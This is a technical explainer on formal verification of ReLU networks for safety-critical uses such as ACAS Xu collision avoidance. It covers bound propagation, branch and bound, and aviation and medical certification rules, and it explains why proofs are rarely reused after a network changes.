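# Reusing proofs in the formal verification of neural networks for safety-critical deployment

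## What a verifier proves and how it computes the proof

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given region. The region usually contains infinitely many points, so testing the network on a finite sample can miss a failure. Researchers are interested in such proofs mainly for safety-critical uses, such as driving, medical devices and aircraft collision avoidance, where even a rare wrong output can do serious harm.

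A program that attempts such a proof is called a verifier. A verifier that has just proved one property of a network normally starts from scratch when given a slightly different property or a slightly retrained network. Several research groups have tried to avoid this repeated work by reusing parts of the earlier proof. What they can reuse depends on what the verifier computes to reach an answer. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of that computation.

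### Networks, specifications and queries

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as one score per class. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification. In a ReLU network the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum plus the bias. A neuron is in its active phase when z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is in its inactive phase and outputs 0. The weighted sums are linear and easy to reason about, but the phases make verification difficult.

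A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet on all of them. A query is a request to check one specification on one network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) represents a query as a pair of sets, the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, and the verifier checks whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. This common convention can confuse newcomers, because "unsat" is the good answer (no such input exists, so the property holds) and "sat" means that the verifier has found a violation.

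Much of the literature concerns local robustness. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) defines a network as locally robust at an input if all inputs in its neighbourhood receive the same label. The neighbourhood usually contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most some small number ε. For an image, this lets each pixel become slightly lighter or darker independently of the others. The output condition is that the original class scores higher than every other class. There are too many possible images to check one by one. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that a 784-pixel image with only two permitted values per pixel already gives 2^784 cases.

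A global property has no reference input. It constrains the network over a whole operating region, which an engineer can often describe in physical terms. The best-known examples come from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, who tried their verifier on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of their properties covers every situation in which the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In all of these situations the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. (In these networks a low score is a favourable one.)

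A proof establishes only the property in its specification. A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph, and the property still holds if the network gives every image in that neighbourhood the same wrong label.

### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample, an allowed input whose output violates the property. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown" for a property that is true.

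*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers in terms of minimisation. The output condition is expressed as a single quantity f that must not be negative, and f* is the true minimum of f over the allowed inputs. A complete verifier can determine f* exactly, or at least its sign. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on f*, which takes less computation. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, f* could have either sign, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

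A sound verifier computes an output range that is too wide, so that it includes every output the network can produce. SobolBox, an entrant in the field's 2026 competition, instead samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones and estimates the range from the outputs it finds. That estimate lies inside the true range, so the tool can miss a violation just outside the estimate. In the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the tool's own description calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

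Most soundness arguments assume real numbers, but networks and verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Singh and colleagues account for these by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They note that Reluplex, among other tools, does not do this and can therefore miss violations. Rounding also affects how the competition organisers check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues re-run each one in a fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that numerical details may still determine whether an input extremely close to the boundary counts as a violation.

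### A small network that intervals cannot settle

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2 + 0.5

The specification allows every x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 and requires y ≥ 0.

The simplest method uses intervals. Since both inputs lie in [0, 1], the sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and the difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and replaces the negative values in the second with 0, so h1 lies in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1]. The smallest y these intervals allow combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This proves that y ≥ −0.5, which is true but too weak to prove the property, so the verifier returns "unknown".

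This procedure is bound propagation: computing, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the neurons can take. The set at one layer is the abstract state of that layer. Here the abstract state of the hidden layer is the rectangle of all pairs (h1, h2) with h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1]. (Some reuse methods store an abstract state of this kind, once proved safe, as a template for later queries.)

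The rectangle includes pairs of h1 and h2 values that no input can produce. For h1 to be 0, both inputs must be 0. For h2 to be 1, x1 must be 1 and x2 must be 0. No input does both, but separate intervals don't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same x1. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "spurious counterexample" for a point like the corner where y equals −0.5, which is in the approximation but corresponds to no real input.

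### Splitting the query into cases

The way out is to divide the inputs according to the sign of x1 − x2.

If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron is active and h2 = x1 − x2. The first neuron is active throughout the region, so h1 = x1 + x2. Substituting both gives y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2·x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.

If x1 ≤ x2, the second neuron is inactive and h2 = 0. Then y = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is again at least 0.5.

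Every allowed input falls under one of the two cases, so y ≥ 0.5 everywhere and the property holds with a margin. The bound is exact because y equals 0.5 along the whole edge x2 = 0.

The substitution matters as much as the split. With intervals alone, the case x1 ≥ x2 still allows h1 = 0 together with h2 = 1, which yields −0.5. Splitting helped because it turned the network into a linear formula, which the verifier then simplified before putting in any numbers.

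The second neuron needed a split because its input interval, [−1, 1], contains both negative and positive values. Such a neuron is called unstable. The first neuron, with input interval [0, 2], is stable and needs no split. Stability depends on the specification as well as the network. If the specification had allowed only x1 in [0.6, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5], the difference x1 − x2 would have been at least 0.1, and both neurons would have been stable. Stability also depends on how tight the computed bounds are, because a loose interval can contain both negative and positive values when the neuron's true input range does not.

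Branch and bound applies this splitting systematically. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole query. If these don't settle it, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates a subproblem for each of the neuron's two phases, and computes bounds for each subproblem. It keeps splitting any subproblems that remain unsettled. These splits form a search tree whose root is the original query. Each split adds two branches, and each leaf is a case that the verifier has settled or still has to examine. The tree for the small network has a root and two leaves, both settled. A property is proved once every leaf is settled, and a real counterexample at any leaf refutes it.

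The method is complete because the splitting must end. Once every neuron has a fixed phase, the network is a single linear function, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, and checking a linear function against linear constraints is easy. The difficulty is the number of cases. Each unstable neuron has two phases, so k of them give up to 2^k combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons; if all were unstable, the tree could have 2^300 leaves, a number with 91 digits.

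Actual trees are usually far smaller than that, because the verifier can use bounds to settle many branches near the top. Ugare and colleagues work through a network with four ReLU neurons in which the first bound is −7, but the proof needs a bound of at least 0. Splitting on all four neurons in every branch would produce 16 leaves. Their verifier finishes after four splits, with five leaves and nine bound computations.

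The size of the tree depends heavily on the choice of split, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses. In the toy network, the verifier could split the input region instead of fixing a neuron's phase. Halving the range of x1 proves the property with intervals alone. For x1 in [0, 0.5], h1 is at least 0 and h2 at most 0.5, so y ≥ 0; for x1 in [0.5, 1], h1 is at least 0.5 and h2 at most 1, so again y ≥ 0. Halving the range of x2 helps much less, because the lower bound on y is still −0.5 in the lower half. Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. It works poorly for images because they have so many input dimensions, which is the reason *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives for splitting on neurons.

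### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

A cleverer method probably can't avoid the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every such query in time polynomial in the query's size.

Their argument encodes 3-SAT as a neural network verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms. If q1, q2 and q3 are the terms of one clause, each equal to 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. The network adds up these values for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach n. A verifier that was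 fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the published proof. First, the inputs are real numbers, so the construction must force each one close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring the value to equal ε would fix this, since within the range from 0 to 1, only the end points give that value. Second, the proof did not show that a violating input, if one exists, has a reasonably short description. The theorem still holds with both repairs, and Sälzer and Lange strengthen it by showing that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

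All of this concerns the worst case over every possible network and specification, and doesn't settle how hard a particular query is. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the neurons, and Sälzer and Lange derive from their own proof that the problem becomes polynomial when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant. In practice, the number of unstable neurons matters most, because stable ones behave linearly. A network with a million neurons, six of them unstable on the region in question, needs at most 64 linear cases. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and anything that makes more neurons stable, such as a smaller region, tighter bounds or a different way of training, can greatly shrink the search.

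Anyone can check a violation by running the network once on the offending input, but a proof that no violation exists may have to be much longer. Unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no proof of polynomial length in any format that a computer can check efficiently. The search tree behind a verdict of "proved" can be large and take a lot of computation to build, which is a good reason to keep it for reuse.

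### Boxes, zonotopes and DeepPoly

A verifier settles a branch sooner when its bounds are tighter, and how tight they are depends on the shape it uses for its abstract states. Three shapes are common in work on proof reuse.

A box is the collection of independent intervals from the example above. Computing it takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends, but the box keeps no information about how neurons depend on each other.

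A zonotope keeps some of that dependence. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, so h1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 exactly. The verifier has to approximate the unstable neuron. DeepZ, the system presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), encloses the ReLU curve between two parallel lines and covers the gap between them with a new error term, giving h2 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3. Subtracting the two expressions cancels part of e1, which a box cannot do, and leaves y = 1.25 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3. The smallest possible value is 1.25 − 1.25 = 0, so the zonotope proves y ≥ 0 without any split.

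DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) stores an interval for each neuron, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower bound is either 0 or z, whichever leaves less area between the bounds. In the example, this gives h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5. The verifier then substitutes backwards until only inputs remain: y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, which is at least 0.

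| Method | What it keeps for each neuron | Proved lower bound on y | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | One interval | −0.5 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | A centre and shared error terms | 0 | Grows with the number of error terms; each unstable neuron adds one |
| DeepPoly | Two linear bounds and an interval | 0 | Back-substitution through all earlier layers |
| Split on h2, then substitution | An exact formula in each case | 0.5 | Up to twice the work for each split |

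Both of the tighter shapes give bounds that only just meet the specification. If it had required y ≥ 0.25, they too would have ended in "unknown", and only the split would have proved it.

The two shapes also lose precision in different ways, and neither is always better. The zonotope's parallel lines allow values of h2 down to −0.5, which a ReLU can never output, whereas DeepPoly's lower bound excludes them. On a fully connected network with 1,810 hidden neurons for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, Singh and colleagues proved 69% of the robustness properties with DeepPoly and 46% with zonotopes, and DeepPoly was faster. On a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to resist such changes, both proved 97% at a pixel change of 0.1, but zonotopes took 5 seconds on average and DeepPoly took 50. At 0.2, zonotopes proved one percentage point more than DeepPoly,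 while at 0.3 DeepPoly proved 43% and zonotopes 37%.

DeepPoly takes time proportional to n²·L to find the interval of one neuron, where n is the size of the largest layer and L is the number of layers. Zonotopes need more computation as their list of error terms grows during the analysis. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions that verifiers commonly drop some of these terms heuristically, which reduces precision.

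Reusing a proof requires testing whether one abstract state lies inside another. The ease of this test matters little in a single run but becomes a criterion for choosing a shape when proofs are reused. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, find that this criterion favours the box, the crudest shape. Testing whether a state lies inside a box takes two comparisons per neuron once the state's outer intervals are known. The same test is infeasible in high dimensions for a general zonotope, and it requires solving a linear program for DeepPoly's shape.

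### How current tools combine bounds and splits

Ordinary bound propagation is fast, but it cannot use the conditions that branch and bound adds when it splits a problem. Suppose that the verifier has split on x1 ≥ x2 and now needs a lower bound on 2·x1 − x2. On this branch the quantity is never negative, but bound propagation ignores the condition, minimises over the whole square of inputs and returns −1. Older verifiers called a linear programming solver on every branch, which takes the condition into account but is slow. Wang and colleagues instead subtract β·(x1 − x2) from the quantity, for some β ≥ 0. The subtracted term is never negative on the branch, so any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the original quantity there. With β = 1 the expression becomes x1, and the bound rises from −1 to 0. Their verifier searches for good values of β by gradient ascent, which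 runs quickly on graphics processors.

Most leading tools now run some version of the same loop. Many begin by searching for a counterexample, since finding one ends the query. If the search fails, they propagate bounds for the whole region. If those bounds are too loose, they split the problem, bound the open subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor, discard the settled ones and split again. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this pairing of linear bounds with branch and bound as the state of the art. The tools in the report by Ladner and colleagues differ mostly in their components. α,β-CROWN, which took first place in 2026, uses linear bounds like DeepPoly's with adjustable slopes, adds the β terms and sends some smaller networks to an integer programming solver. PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, but PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks,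 while CORA splits on both at once. NeuralSAT learns from failed combinations of phases, as logic solvers do. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, looks for a counterexample, propagates bounds without splitting and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose.

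## Where verification enters the path from training to deployment

A team that builds a safety-critical network may have to run thousands of verification queries before deploying it, and may have to repeat them all if the network later changes. ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, is a convenient example of these steps because researchers have worked on the same set of networks and properties since 2017.

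### Why ACAS Xu became 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to succeed TCAS II, the system that now warns airline pilots of an impending collision. ACAS Xu's designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each manoeuvre leads to possible next situations with given probabilities. They use this model to compute a score in advance for every advisory in every situation, and store the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

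The table is too large for onboard computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw scores at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, but it still takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table.

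Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, two angles, the two aircraft's speeds, the time left before the aircraft come into conflict, and the previous advisory. The prototypes use 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 13,305 weights and biases in total, so all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

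The networks reproduce the table only approximately. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the two best network designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. A disagreement can be harmless, but it can also turn the aircraft towards the intruder, so verification has to show that the compressed system is still safe.

### From a requirement to queries

A system requirement might be that the drone must never turn towards a nearby intruder. Engineers must define "nearby" and "towards" in terms of distances, angles and scores before a verifier can check this requirement. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind for ACAS Xu. Some apply only to certain networks, because each network handles one time value and one previous advisory. The usual benchmark tests four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total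 of 186 queries.

Those ten properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unconstrained. A much stronger requirement is that the network agree with the original table everywhere. The earlier study divided the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines and checked for each box whether the network could give an advisory that the table did not allow. Although it fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only a time value of zero, this still produced 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly checked them first, and two slower solvers, one of them Reluplex, checked the boxes it left undecided.

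Where the tools could not prove agreement, the designers stored the original table entries for the box. On board, the system would check these stored entries first and use the network only for all other situations. Christensen and colleagues call this combination a Safety Net. Their own version uses no formal proof. They run the network on every point of a finite grid and store a correction wherever the output is wrong. This guarantees the right advisory only at the grid points, while the box proofs also cover the values between them.

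Surrogate networks, which replace a slower numerical model, need different specifications. One in *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lets the inputs vary by 5% around a reference point and requires every output to stay between a lower and an upper limit. The verifier looks for the largest amount by which any output can exceed its limits, and the property holds if that amount is zero or less. Another specification requires monotonicity in some of the inputs, meaning that increasing one of them can move the output in only one direction. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière) presents a method from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that divides the input space into regions and proves a limit on the network's error in each, so one requirement again becomes many queries.

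Specifications can change during a project even if the network stays the same, and whether earlier proofs still hold depends on the direction of the change. If the drone's permitted top speed falls, the input range shrinks and every proof still holds, because a property proved for all inputs in a region also holds for any part of it. If the top speed rises, the old proofs cover the old speeds and the verifier only has to check the added ones. A stricter output condition requires a new proof unless the old one had some margin, as the proof by splitting did for the small network in the previous section.

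### How the network changes after training

Aviation engineers traditionally picture development as a V. The left arm goes down from system requirements to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended the V to a W. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, presented in September 2025), which compares European and American rules, explains a similar scheme in the draft industry standard. In the first V, the team specifies the machine learning component, collects data, trains a model and verifies it. In the second, it implements the model on the aircraft's hardware and integrates it with the conventional systems.

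Developers could use formal proof twice, once on the trained model and once on the version that will fly. These are often different networks. Training usually runs on large computers with high-precision arithmetic, and the team may then compress the model to fit a small onboard processor. EASA wants developers to document any such conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. NASA's (2024) report on the evidence needed for aircraft with learned components also covers each step from trained model to executable program, and includes formal methods among the possible sources of evidence.

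Ugare and colleagues list the common reasons for modifying a trained or deployed network. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers, which saves memory and speeds up computation. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons. Fine-tuning continues the training, typically on new data. Repair changes the weights to fix outputs known to be wrong, while trying to preserve the network's accuracy elsewhere. Transfer learning adapts the network to a different task.

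| Change | What it alters | Earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Every weight slightly, and often the arithmetic | None applies to the new version |
| Pruning | Many weights; the architecture too if neurons disappear | None applies to the new version |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, usually in many layers | None applies to the new version |
| Repair | Weights, sometimes only a few | None applies, even for properties unrelated to the fault |
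| Transfer learning | Weights, and often the output layer and the task | None applies, and some specifications lose their meaning |
| Smaller input range or looser output condition | The specification | All still hold |
| Larger input range | The specification | They hold for the old range only |
| Stricter output condition | The specification | They hold only if the proved bound has enough margin |
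| New processor or software library | Order and rounding of the calculations | They hold for the network on paper; whether they hold for the running program is a separate question |

A property can remain true after an update invalidates its proof. In the small network from the previous section, y = h1 − h2 + 0.5, and the requirement was y ≥ 0. If an update changes the weight on h2 from −1 to −1.2, the lowest possible output falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the property still holds. With a weight of −1.6, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 1 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the property fails. The original proof depended on the exact weight and doesn't cover either update, so someone has to redo at least part of the argument to determine whether the property holds.

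ACAS Xu is divided into 45 networks, so if engineers retrain one, the proofs about each of the other 44 remain valid. Proofs about the whole system in flight are easier to invalidate. In these closed-loop proofs, the verifier follows the aircraft over many time steps, during which each advisory affects the next situation and the system may switch from one network to another. A repair to any network that the aircraft might use along the way can invalidate the result, as can a change in the assumptions about how fast the aircraft turns.

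A Safety Net also depends on the particular network, since its stored table entries correct that network's errors. Retraining may remove some errors and introduce others in boxes that previously passed, so the designers would have to check all 304,000 boxes again to learn which table entries the new version needs.

### What projects use as evidence today

Formal proof plays little part in fielded neural networks so far, and projects rely mainly on testing. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are prototypes. Ugare and colleagues attribute the reliance on testing to the effort of repeating verification after each change, and wrote in 2023 that developers "still rely on test set accuracy" as their main measure of quality. The aviation projects described since then have also relied largely on tests.

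Recommended Cruise Level, from Collins Aerospace, is one of the few approval cases with public details. It uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot, a task that previously took a heavier computation. Aviation engineers grade software by design assurance level, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Collins chose a level D function for its first attempt. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results as evidence that the model met its requirements. The two sides then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an FAA issue paper.

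*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel the company had worked on this with the FAA for more than a year. Ford also said that Collins freezes a model after training and verifying it, so that the same input always gives the same output. Another panellist, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation, hoped for periodic updates without full recertification, but said that regulators and industry had yet to define how these would work. Freezing a model avoids the need to repeat proofs as long as nobody needs to change the model.

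For conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute, and unexecuted code is a warning sign. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Large test sets still provide statistical evidence about ordinary operation.

Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for air-to air collision avoidance, which found that no existing tool was both complete and scalable. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition on closed-loop problems that had four tools and 12 benchmarks, a small number compared with the range of networks that companies want to put into aircraft.

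### What the aviation rules ask for

EASA has gone further than most regulators in considering formal proof. In April 2023, it published a report with Collins Aerospace on a project named ForMuLA, short for "Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance". Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that gives confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Collins Aerospace (2023) summarised the result as a proposal to use formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key certification objectives. The project tried the methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will remain usable. The EASA report recommends no specific tool, and scalability remains a problem.

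In its March 2024 guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, EASA asks for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and for evidence of robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, and describe formal methods as one of several techniques still "being explored" as acceptable means of compliance. A means of compliance is one way of satisfying a rule, and there may be others, so an applicant can offer EASA a formal proof but doesn't have to.

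For now, EASA's guidance also excludes machine learning components at levels A and B, the most critical, and any that do not learn offline from labelled examples. Researchers have developed formal verification furthest on networks that do the job of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system. Such a network would probably fall into an excluded level, because a wrong advisory could have catastrophic results.

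If the onboard computing platform or the development environment changes, EASA requires an impact analysis to decide which assurance objectives the developer must reassess. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. In principle, the developer could still reuse evidence, but would have to justify each piece. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) mentions sensitivity to model updates as one way AI differs from conventional software, and lists change management among the subjects on which authorities need evidence.

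EASA is still preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The agency took comments on the draft until 12 August.

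The industry standard that is supposed to supply much of the detail is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

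The first edition of the standard will cover only models that stop learning before deployment, at level C or below. The 2025 presentation doesn't mention formal methods, although Ducoffe presents robustness verification as a way to meet the standard's needs during development. The presentation also doesn't describe a shorter procedure for updates. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which suggests that a developer would have to qualify a changed model again.

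In the United States, the FAA settles questions about machine learning case by case, as it did with Collins. Its first approvals will be for models that do not change after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA would like the joint standard to focus more on the deployed model and less on the development process. The FAA wants applicants to measure sensitivity, among other properties, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. A proof of local robustness bounds this change over a whole region of inputs, so it could be useful evidence even though the FAA does not require it.

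### Planned changes under the EU AI Act and the FDA's rules

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and requires their providers to test them, but it doesn't mention formal proof. Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

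For systems that continue to learn after deployment, the Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. A provider that fine-tunes its network every month therefore has good reason to describe the planned updates, and the checks each must pass, from the start.

These provisions do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves aviation products to aviation law, and its Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. They do not include the definition of a substantial modification, which is in another part of the Act, so a drone maker has to look to EASA's own rules on changes.

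The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed arrangement for planned updates. Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and validate them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make these changes without a new submission if it follows the agreed procedure. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

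The FDA's guidance focuses on data, retraining and performance tests with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and does not mention formal proof. A company could still make a proof one of its criteria, for example by promising to release an updated network only if a verifier has proved a given list of properties. It would then have to verify every property on the list again for each update, and the time this takes would limit how often it could release updates.

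### How the queries add up

Suppose a hypothetical team has 45 networks, as in ACAS Xu, and ten specifications that apply to all of them. Over the life of the product, the team produces 12 versions: the trained networks, a quantised set for the onboard computer, and ten later updates. If every version changes all the networks, the team has 45 × 10 × 12 = 5,400 queries to settle. If each later update repairs only one network, the number falls to 2 × 450 + 10 × 10 = 1,000.

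Checking agreement with the original table would take far more queries. Checking 12 full versions would take 3,648,000, at one query for each of the 304,000 boxes. Those boxes cover only one pair of aircraft speeds and one time value.

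## What a fresh run costs and why nothing carries over

A single query can take anything from under a second to more than an hour, so running thousands or even millions of them can take too long. Verifiers normally start each query without using any earlier result. The reason is partly mathematical, since most of what a verifier computes is valid only for one network and one input region, but the tools also throw away some information that they could have kept.

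### Each bound depends on the bounds before it

A verifier that propagates bounds computes each neuron's interval from the intervals in the previous layer. The small network from the first section has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2 + 0.5. If an engineer widens the range of x1 from [0, 1] to [0, 1.1], the sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2.1] and the difference x1 − x2 in [−1, 1.1]. Both hidden intervals grow, and the lower bound on y computed from them falls from −0.5 to −0.6. In a deeper network, the change would continue through every later layer.

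Reusing the old bounds here would be unsound. DeepPoly, for example, bounds an unstable neuron from above by a line that depends on the neuron's interval. For the old interval, the line gives h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5. At the new corner x1 = 1.1, x2 = 0, the neuron outputs 1.1, but the old line allows at most 1.05. A verifier that kept this line could therefore "prove" a property that does not hold.

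*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier of this type repeats its backward substitution at every layer, because it needs the interval of each ReLU's input before it can place the lines. The lines at layer six therefore depend on the input region and on every weight in the first six layers.

Some bounds remain valid after a change. If an update alters only the weight on h2 in the output formula, the intervals of h1 and h2 stay correct because the verifier computes them without using that weight. If the input region shrinks, all the old bounds still hold, though they may be looser than necessary. But quantisation and most fine-tuning change weights from the first layer onwards, so the verifier cannot safely reuse any bound computed from those weights.

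### What a finished search leaves behind

The same problem affects the leaves of a search tree. After the previous section's update changed the weight on h2 from −1 to −1.2, splitting on the second neuron still proves the property of the small network, but the verifier must recompute the bound for the active case to confirm this. The bound for the inactive case still holds because h2 is 0 there, so its weight has no effect.

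A change in the first layer also alters which inputs fall on each side of the split. Suppose the second neuron now computes x1 − 1.1·x2. The case "second neuron active" used to contain the inputs with x1 ≥ x2 and now contains those with x1 ≥ 1.1·x2. The old bound applies to a set of inputs that no longer matches either leaf.

The splits can remain useful after the weights change. Ugare and colleagues changed the weights of their example network, which has four ReLU neurons, and reran the verifier from scratch. It computed different bounds but finished with the same tree, after the same nine bound computations. Much of the second run therefore repeated the search for which neurons to split.

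When a query ends, verifiers return a verdict, with a counterexample if they found one, and normally discard the intermediate bounds and the search tree. This design choice keeps memory use down and makes each run independent, so an error in one can't affect the next. The yearly competition also encourages it, because the organisers run every tool through a script that takes one network, one specification and one time limit. One entrant, SobolBox, does cache samples and output bounds between runs, but its positive verdicts are unsound regardless of the caching.

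Ladner and colleagues measured the tools' start-up overhead on trivial networks at 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 10.9 seconds for ACT. Restarting α,β-CROWN for each of the 304,000 boxes in the ACAS Xu table comparison would take almost 20 days in start-up time alone. Keeping the program running and loading the network once avoids this delay without reusing any proof.

### Why proofs about ordinary software survive edits better

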